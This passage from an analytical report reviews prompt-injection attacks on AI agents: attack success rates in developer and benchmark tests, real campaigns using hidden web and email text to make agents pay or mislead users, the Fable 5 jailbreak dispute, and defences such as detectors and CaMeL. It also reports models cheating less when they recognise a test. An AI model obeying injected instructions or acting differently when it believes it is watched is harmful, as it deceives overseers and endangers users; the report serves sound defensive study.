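The first two columns cover the same models and scenarios, but the success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% with the earlier attacker to over 90% with the stronger one. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but was the least robust of the four models against the stronger one. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak.

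Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive and not a guide to what real attackers achieve. Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent. This objection is fair, but it applies less to popular coding agents, because anyone can buy access to one and rehearse on a public software project before attacking the people who work on it.

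In another respect the test was lenient. Shade had adapted to earlier Claude models and not to Fable 5.1, so the test measured how well its attacks transferred to the newer model. An attacker who trained on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

The probes cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. They had much less effect on the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack, which fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. An attacker who can try 200 times would therefore still get through in nearly every scenario. In practice, each attempt that a probe flags also gives somebody a chance to notice the attack, which the success rate does not reflect.

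### The older model behind the new one

When separate classifiers detect a dangerous cybersecurity or biology request to Fable 5.1, they can pass it to an older model to answer, usually Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. Coding work often resembles hacking closely enough to trigger the switch.

In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack was on one of those requests, so attacks on Opus 4.8 must have succeeded about 89% of the time. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. With the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered only 369, and none of those attacks succeeded either.

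This does not prove that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune, because the classifier did not divide the requests at random. An injection that tells an agent to steal passwords looks more like hacking than one that asks for a harmless-seeming change to a file. If the classifier sent the most effective attacks to Opus 4.8, Fable 5.1 was not tested on them. A fair comparison would turn off the classifiers and give both models the same attacks. Anthropic could run it, but outside testers can't, because Anthropic now requires them to keep the classifiers on.

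The effect of the switch varies between tests. It made almost no difference on the Gray Swan benchmark, where about half of the coding runs went to Opus 4.8. Over the whole benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time on older models and 0.07% on Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 therefore holds up well against a fixed list of attacks, but not against a program that may have been trained to attack it or a closely related model.

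In Anthropic's browser test, most of the successful attacks occurred when an older model, Opus 4.8, stepped in. The test had 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, and 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%). Opus 4.8 stepped in during about 11% of attempts, which included 20 of the 29 successes. About one in six attempts involving Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with under 1% of those Fable 5.1 handled alone. The same selection problem applies here, although the gap is large.

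The overall rate matters to anyone choosing an agent, because they can't control which model answers. For now, a safeguard meant to stop models from helping with hacking has made users more exposed to another danger. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

Anthropic repeated the browser test with auto mode, which combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions. None of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, even if the attempts were independent. The attackers had also developed their attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they could not adapt them to Fable 5.1 or to these defences.

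### Weighing a developer's own figures

Anthropic sells the models it is testing, and it decides which tests to run and how to describe them. For example, it judged that all the successful browser attacks were in low-severity scenarios, which outsiders cannot verify. But the September card also includes unflattering results. Anthropic reports the 56.87% figure and says it will make the stronger attacker its main coding test. It also reports that Sonnet 5, an earlier model, did better than Fable 5.1 in the coding and browser tests when neither model had extra safeguards.

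Attack success rates can be hard to compare even when they are reported honestly. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites the June system card, in which an adaptive attack on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic reported 9.70% for Fable 5. Part of the increase comes from counting the answers that Opus 4.8 gave on Fable 5's behalf, which it did for 99% of requests. But the June rate for Opus 4.8 was only 2.09%, so something else about the test must have changed too. Gray Swan also discovered that some runs in earlier tests that were labelled as having no reasoning had used it. Plotting the June and September figures on one graph would wrongly suggest that Fable 5's security had collapsed.

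Outside testing helps, but here it is not entirely independent of the developers. Gray Swan ran the Arena, built the benchmark and supplied Shade, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the Arena paper. Gray Swan also gives each developer the successful attacks on that developer's models and on open models. This is a sensible way to get weaknesses fixed, but a developer could also train on attacks much like those in the next benchmark, which would improve its score more than its resistance to new attacks.

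Comparisons between developers need the most care. Gray Swan tested Claude without special protection against injection, while other companies' models may have had some, which would put Claude at a disadvantage. The benchmark may also have favored Claude, because the set of successful attacks from the Arena consisted mostly of attacks that had worked on less robust models, and these seldom worked on Claude. Gray Swan chose the newer set for attacks that work on many models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the contests, which should reduce this advantage. But a new model may share weaknesses with an older one from the same company, so attacks designed for the older model could still work on it. These details might explain the gap between Opus 5 at 4.8% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, but a gap between 1.0% and 53% is too wide for them to explain.

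The comparison uses Gray Swan's tests because developers do not all publish the same measurements. When VentureBeat compared three developers' security reports, it cited an independent test by Promptfoo in which the jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures. Comparing only what developers disclose would penalise the more open ones, because a company that publishes a rate of 56.87% can look worse than one that publishes nothing.

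The September results are also one version old, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions improved vision among other changes. Better vision could help an agent notice a suspicious message on the screen, but it could also help the agent read small text that an attacker has planted. The rates for Fable 5.1 therefore may not apply to its successor, whose system card has its own section on prompt injection, as the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show.

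Newer models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its behavioural test transcripts, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.2 (the same model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards) had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

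A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, used one task and did not involve prompt injection. If injections work the same way, an agent that recognises a test will look safer in a system card than it is on a user's computer, and the problem will be worse for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

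## Attacks seen against systems in use

Contest organisers know how many attacks people tried and how many worked, but nobody keeps such a record for products in everyday use. The evidence consists of scattered reports of attacks that security companies found, flaws that researchers demonstrated in live products, and claims that developers dispute. An injected instruction found on a website proves that somebody wanted to manipulate a model, but not that any model obeyed. When researchers demonstrate a flaw, they prove that the product would have obeyed, but criminals may never have tried to exploit it.

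### Websites that ask agents for money

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns against agents. The first used a website that posed as documentation for a Python library and was stuffed with keywords to rank high in search results. The site contained instructions, hidden from people, for agents to fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. It took payment by card or in cryptocurrency, and buyers who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. Zscaler traced ten code repositories to the same attacker, each linked to a similar site.

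No agent is known to have paid. *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, published by SC Media, reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but no payment matched the small sum the site requested. Card payments can't be ruled out, because they would not appear in the wallet's public history. Even a matching payment could have come from a person, since the site showed human visitors the same payment options. Victims could easily overlook a loss of $1 to $5, and Amit Banker of Zscaler suggested to SC Media that the attacker kept the amounts in that range to stay below fraud alerts and agents' spending limits.

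Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it browsing and payment tools, and sent it to the site with each of 26 models. No real money was at risk. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. Zscaler says this demonstrates "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for a test in a sandbox with no spending limit. The test also lacked a comparison page without the hidden text. The visible text asked for the money too, so a model might have paid without any injection.

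The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden text instructing models to treat it as the official one and rank it first. When Zscaler also gave the models the real site for comparison, none of the 26 accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other sources that did not include the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. Zscaler reports these as two failures in 26 models, although they occurred in different tests.

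The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, overstates these findings. It states that the attackers caused agents to make unauthorised payments, causing financial losses, but Zscaler showed payments only in its own sandbox. A researcher who counted successful attacks from the database would wrongly include this one.

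### Emails with two readers

A phishing email can now target both a person and the assistant that summarises that person's inbox. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes one that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. It looked like internal correspondence, came from a public-sector domain and had a good score from the spam filter. It carried a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting, and gave the reader the password in the message. It also contained hidden text that could make the assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent.

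This attack would be cognitive hacking in both senses of the term. The attacker manipulates the model so that it will change what a person believes, much as the false press release about Emulex changed what investors believed. The assistant doesn't need permission to send money or delete files, because the employee does the damage by trusting the summary. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority.

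Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not report that any assistant obeyed. Barracuda's examples also include a CV with hidden instructions for a screening tool to score the candidate 10 out of 10, much like David C's example.

Two reports from August 2026 add evidence of interest in the method. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) notes that white text on a white background, an old trick for fooling search engines, has turned up in a US court filing. Neither finding shows that a model obeyed an injected instruction.

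### How common injected web pages are

The broadest count comes from Google, whose threat-intelligence teams published a scan of the public web in April 2026. They used Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion pages each month. A program first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as those telling a model to disregard its instructions. Gemini then classified each match as fitting the page's subject or seeming out of place, and people reviewed the results. This filtering was necessary because most initial matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

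Many of the real injections were not serious attacks. Some were pranks, such as one that told assistants to change their tone. Some site owners asked for extra context in AI summaries, tried to get assistants to recommend their business, or told AI systems to stay away. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete files on a user's machine, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It found few signs that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

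The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, which makes this figure hard to interpret. Suppose the November snapshot had n malicious pages. The rise is then 0.32n, and if pages appeared independently, the difference between two such counts would vary by chance by about √(2.32n):

- With 50 pages in November, the rise is 16 and the chance variation is about 11.
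- With 1,000 pages in November, the rise is 320 and the chance variation is about 48.

Chance could easily explain the first rise but not the second. One person copying an injection across many pages would make chance variation larger still. The size of the snapshots also matters, because three billion pages would contain 50% more injections than two billion even if the rate of injections per page stayed the same. Google does not say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size.

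The scan also could not find attacks in private email, on most social media, or on any page behind a login, because Common Crawl does not include them. Searching for familiar phrases finds careless attackers more easily than careful ones, so the low sophistication that Google reports may partly result from this search method. The scan covered only the text of each page, so it would have missed instructions written inside images.

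### Flaws shown in live products

Researchers have used images to attack products in public use, as in the image-scaling attack on Google's assistants. In October 2025 the browser company Brave disclosed another such attack, on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Comet users could take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. Brave placed text on a page in a colour so close to the background that a person would hardly see it, and the assistant read the text from the screenshot and treated it as commands. Brave could not tell whether Comet used a separate text-recognition step, because the browser's code is not public. If it did, Perplexity could have filtered the extracted text before it reached the model.

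Brave tested a second AI browser, Fellou, which resisted hidden instructions better than the first. But it followed visible instructions on a web page even when the user had only asked it to visit the page.

The same week, Perplexity described its defences, which include classifiers to detect injected instructions and a request for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. Brave had reported in August 2025 that Comet followed instructions in the ordinary text of web pages. Perplexity said it had fixed the problem, and Brave at first agreed, but after publishing its findings Brave discovered that the fix was incomplete, which suggests some caution about declaring such flaws fixed. Brave sells a competing browser and so has a reason to look for flaws in Comet, but demonstrations like these are still easier to trust than a vendor's statistics, because the company whose product is criticised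 can try to reproduce them.

Attackers can also use images to get stolen data out. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, it could put confidential information into the web address of an image. The data would then leave the company when the software tried to load the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected. The injected instructions were ordinary text, so counting EchoLeak as an "image-based" incident would exaggerate how often attackers get instructions into a model through images.

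### Why pictures and sound are missing from the record

The websites, emails and court filing all used hidden text, rather than a picture or recording, to carry the instruction. The evidence that pictures and recordings can also carry instructions into products comes from researchers, and nearly all of it concerns pictures.

One likely reason is that attackers don't need pictures yet. They can put text on a web page that is completely hidden from people but clear to software, which is hard to do with lettering in a photograph. But this works only on agents that read the page's underlying text. An agent that works entirely from screenshots sees what a person sees, so text placed off the screen would never reach it. If more agents start to work this way, attackers will have to use visible or nearly visible words, as Brave did.

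Pictures are also missing from the record because investigators mostly search text. Google's scan could not have found an instruction in a photograph, and the four hiding methods that Barracuda says it saw frequently all conceal text. A computed perturbation would be even harder to find because it contains no words. The absence of pictures is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using them.

Successful attacks are probably undercounted. An agent can take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its reply, as happened in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and a real user would then have nothing to report. But most of the reports come from companies that sell protection, which have a reason to make the threat sound large, though they also have the access to email and web traffic that lets them find it. These companies include Zscaler, Barracuda and Palo Alto Networks, whose research team,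 Unit 42, published *Fooling AI Agents* about injections observed on the web. Google, which sells both AI models and security services, described most of what it found as unsophisticated.

Agent developers could search their logs for the sites that Zscaler listed and count how often an agent opened one and how often it then tried to pay. That would give a success rate in real use with a known denominator, which none of these reports provides.

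### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

The most consequential claim of 2026 was about a jailbreak, and the published accounts of it don't mention images or audio. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

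A well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator made the first challenge almost immediately, claiming to have obtained useful answers on topics including cybersecurity and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, according to Anthropic, some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. Anthropic also said that talking the model out of a refusal was not a true jailbreak, because separate classifiers provide the main protection against the most dangerous requests. The usual definition of a jailbreak doesn't require the answer to be useful. Anthropic's narrower definition measures danger better, but it lets a developer deny a jailbreak when its model's refusals have failed.

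The second challenge came from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic what Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls an "is-informed" letter, an order addressed to a single company. The letter, sent on 12 June, required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

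Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases by leading developers, since no company can prevent every jailbreak.

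The government's explanations put less weight on the jailbreak. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Asked in July whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

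Unnamed officials also blamed the company's conduct. One told Politico that officials had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. An unnamed source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Outsiders cannot check either account.

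The two sides give incompatible accounts of what the bypass made possible. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and all eight could produce it.

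Anthropic's evidence is more specific, and outside experts gave it some support. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, found the bypass easy but considered the behaviour essential for defenders. A flaw has to be found before anyone can repair or exploit it. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed a letter arguing that other models could do the same work.

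However, Amazon's researchers had used code with known vulnerabilities. If weaker models can find the same flaws, the test was too easy to show how much the bypass unlocked. Deciding between the two accounts would require testing the technique on problems only Mythos can solve.

The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models and did not say whether the original concern had been correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for and deal with security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity.

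Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had set off the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named the same centre when the committee asked who assesses such risks.

The classifier flags harmless coding requests more often and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8. That model did badly against Gray Swan's stronger attacker, so more users may now be exposed to prompt injection.

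Anthropic, Amazon and other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Applying its four criteria to Amazon's finding helps explain why the two sides disagreed so sharply.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Low according to Anthropic, high according to officials |
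| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | Narrow according to Anthropic |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work turns it into an attack | Simple to prompt, but the researchers processed the output by hand |
| Discoverability | How easily others can learn it | High once the press had described it |

An official who believes that a jailbreak unlocks Mythos will be alarmed if it is easy to learn and use, but a security engineer who believes that it unlocks only what a free model already offers will care little how many people know it. The scale has no rule for combining its four scores, but the first should probably limit the total, because a technique that adds nothing to existing tools does little harm however widely it spreads.

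## Tests of defences

Developers can try to defend a model by training it to ignore instructions from the wrong source, screening the text it reads, altering pictures before the model processes them, limiting what it can do if an attack succeeds, or asking a person to approve its actions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences and found that most did well on fixed tests but failed against adaptive attacks.

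Their attackers had a lot of computing power, because the aim was to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They also tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

### Marking untrusted text and training models to respect the marks

The defences that add the least computation change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so that the model can identify its source. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

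Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, by giving it examples in which the data contains an instruction and rewarding it for completing the original task. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, which trains a model to treat the prompt and the data as separate sections, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried.

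In earlier work on image classifiers, training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect against new ones. Searching for new attacks during training helped, at least against attacks of the same kind. Large developers have the resources to do this, so their models may resist attacks better than models protected by these research defences.

Some recent results support this. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts to get an email assistant to reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few written rules, and no attempt succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below 0.05%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker. But attacks through tools and outside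 content, which a ranking of sources should stop, succeeded more often.

Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison also describes, suggests why the ranking is fragile. They found that models infer who wrote a passage partly from its style, so a stranger's text can gain authority if it resembles the model's own reasoning. When they rewrote the attacks in a different style but kept the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. An application could rewrite everything it receives in the same way, but an attacker could then prepare text that still works after rewriting, and rewriting a contract or program may change its meaning.

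### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that checks what the main model reads or writes and blocks anything suspicious. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors for prompt injection. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The attackers got more feedback from the detectors than an outsider usually would, but human contestants also got through.

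Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block real ones, so false alarms are the main drawback of this defence. David C warns in particular against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which made up most of the injections that Google found on the public web. Detectors can also help against stronger attacks, as Anthropic's probes did in the coding tests, though they help much less when an attacker can make many attempts.

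### Changing the picture before the model sees it

A computed perturbation depends on the exact values of thousands of pixels, so a small change to the picture can disrupt it. Yang and colleagues tested five defences against their own attack, CrossMPI. They computed the perturbations on one open model and tried them on that model and four others, using three sets of pictures. The first column of figures gives the average over the five models for MSCOCO, a set of everyday photographs. The second gives the lowest and highest rates across the 15 combinations of model and picture set.

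| Defence | What it does | Average attack success, MSCOCO | Range, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94% | |
| DPS | Uses partial views of the picture and a correcting prompt | 29% | 0–72% |
| Random rotation | Turns the picture slightly | 17% | 10–35% |
| Randomisation | Resizes and pads the picture | 16% | 5–39% |
| JPEG compression | Saves the picture again with less fine detail | 9% | 6–25% |
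| SmoothVLM | Combines answers from randomly masked copies | 0.6% | 0–9.8% |

SmoothVLM, the smoothing defence, did best by a wide margin. If it takes a majority vote over the answers to masked copies of the input, it works only when the masks break the perturbation in most copies. Suppose it makes 11 copies and the perturbation has an independent 30% chance of surviving in each. The attack succeeds if the perturbation survives in at least six copies, which happens about 8% of the time. If the chance of survival in each copy is 70%, the attack succeeds about 92% of the time.

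Yang and colleagues optimised CrossMPI's perturbations to survive scaling, rotation, blur, noise and changes in brightness, but not masks. This makes the drop under rotation and resizing more impressive. An attacker who expected smoothing could optimise for masks in the same way, but the figures for SmoothVLM come from a fixed attack. The five models are also old. Smoothing takes more computation, because the model must answer once for each copy, and a mask can hide a detail that the user needs.

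Changes like these are much less effective against written words. Lettering that a model can read usually survives recompression, and a mask that reliably hid an attacker's sentence would also hide the rest of the text on the page. The alternative is to extract the text from the picture and pass it to a text detector. OpenAI used this defence against FigStep, but it did not work for long. Text extraction has the same weaknesses as the detector it relies on, and it misses perturbations and picture puzzles.

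### Paying an invoice with two models

Another family of defences assumes that some attacks will fool the model and limits what those attacks can do. In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into a privileged model, which plans the work and can use tools but never receives outside content, and a quarantined model, which reads that content but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on this design by recording where every value came from and checking that record before each action (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

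Suppose a user uploads a scanned invoice and types "Pay this invoice from Harlow Paper". The scan also contains instructions in faint lettering for AI systems to use a different account number and forward the user's email to a stranger. A system like CaMeL would proceed as follows.

1. The planner, which is the privileged model, reads the typed request and a description of the available tools. It does not see the scan. It writes a short program:

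```
scan = open_file("invoice.png")
account, amount = reader("Find the account number and amount due", scan)
send_money(account, amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program one line at a time.
3. The reader, a quarantined multimodal model, looks at the scan and returns an account number and an amount. The interpreter labels both as coming from an untrusted source.
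4. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against a security rule. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of such a rule, which forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted content.

The instruction to forward email fails completely because only the reader receives it, the reader cannot send email, and the program has no step that sends email. It would fail however well the attacker hid or phrased it, even if the attacker used a computed perturbation.

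The false account number is harder to stop. The reader may return the attacker's number, and with two models alone the program would send the money there. CaMeL's designers pointed out this flaw in Willison's original proposal, using the example of an email address, and added the labels to fix it. Here the rule blocks the payment, but it would also block payment of a genuine invoice, because every number in the scan is untrusted. To pay genuine invoices, the agent needs a second source. It could look up Harlow Paper's account in the company's records, using the name the user typed, and compare the amount with the purchase order. Otherwise it has to ask the user.

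### What an injected instruction can still change

Even then, the attacker keeps some influence. If there is no purchase order, they can inflate the amount, up to the company's limit. If the user had typed only "Pay this invoice", the supplier's name would also come from the scan, and the attacker could direct the money to a different supplier in the records.

An attacker can also influence choices that the plan leaves open. Suppose the plan pays an invoice at once if it is overdue and otherwise schedules the payment. The attacker can then change when the money leaves by giving a false due date, without adding a step to the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses two-model agents formally and concludes that an injection can only make the reader model's answer wrong, but the plan then acts on that answer. It also shows that labels on data are not enough to protect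 every plan. If a plan uses something in the scan to choose between two trusted accounts, the attacker can control the choice even though both account numbers have clean labels.

A quarantined model can also cause harm through the text it writes, for example by giving the user a false summary. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a reply drafted by such a model could contain private data in coded form, or new injections aimed at the user's colleagues. A forged invoice with no hidden instruction would also pass through CaMeL, which tracks where a number came from but not whether the debt is real.

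Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their software converts the program into a diagram of every path it could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. It would reject the three-line program above before the reader opened the scan, and would report the failed path to the planner so that the planner could write a better program. The check treats loops cautiously, so it can also reject a safe program.

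Separation is harder for an agent that works from screenshots, because a planner that cannot see the screen has to plan for every screen the agent might encounter. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Security rules are also hard to write, because the same click can log a user in or delete a file depending on what is on the screen.

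Injected instructions could not add steps to these plans. But a misleading picture can make the perception model's output false, so that the agent follows the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried two ways of cross-checking the perception model's output, and test attacks got past both.

### What separation costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL originally stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks for each model and setting. The table gives the share that succeeded.

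| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In the invoice example, one agent might read the scan and send a payment agent the message "Pay the following" with the scan's text pasted in. The payment agent's planner would treat the whole message, including the attacker's text, as its user's request. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels.

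Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so these fixed attacks could not show whether CaMeL helps it. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the rules about values, so the results show protection against added steps but not against a changed account number.

The test of usefulness used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a larger set of professional tasks that several agents complete together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. One reason for the loss is that the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. Better planners seem to manage this better, so the loss may keep shrinking.

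The loss is larger for agents that use a screen. Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is for five attempts at each of 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the design. On the first attempt, the design completed 28% of them. Five attempts help only if something can recognise which one worked, and for a payment only the first attempt counts. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 6.57 times as many when a second model cross-checked the first.

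Easier forms of containment remove one dangerous ability instead of redesigning the agent. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, restricts the network requests that could carry a user's data to an attacker. It does not stop injections, which OpenAI acknowledges can still make answers wrong. Willison approves of it because fixed rules, rather than another model, block the requests. David C recommends a similar principle, that a model reading someone's content should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's invoice then could not pay anyone until another component took over.

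### People and classifiers as the last check

CaMeL and many simpler agents ask the user when their rules cannot determine whether an action is safe. This works only if the user is attentive. Willison describes a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

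The testers approved requests repeatedly as part of a paid job, so the result applies mostly to routine approvals. People may look more carefully at a rare request involving their own money. An agent can make checking easier by showing the account number beside the one in the supplier's records, rather than only the reader's description of the payment.

Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. In Claude Code's default mode, a classifier now checks each tool call instead of the user (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic says the classifier would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Adding a human reviewer who, like the testers, approved 86.4% of dangerous commands would help little. If the reviewer and the classifier made mistakes independently, the share that got through would fall only from 11% to about 9.5% (11% × 86.4%).

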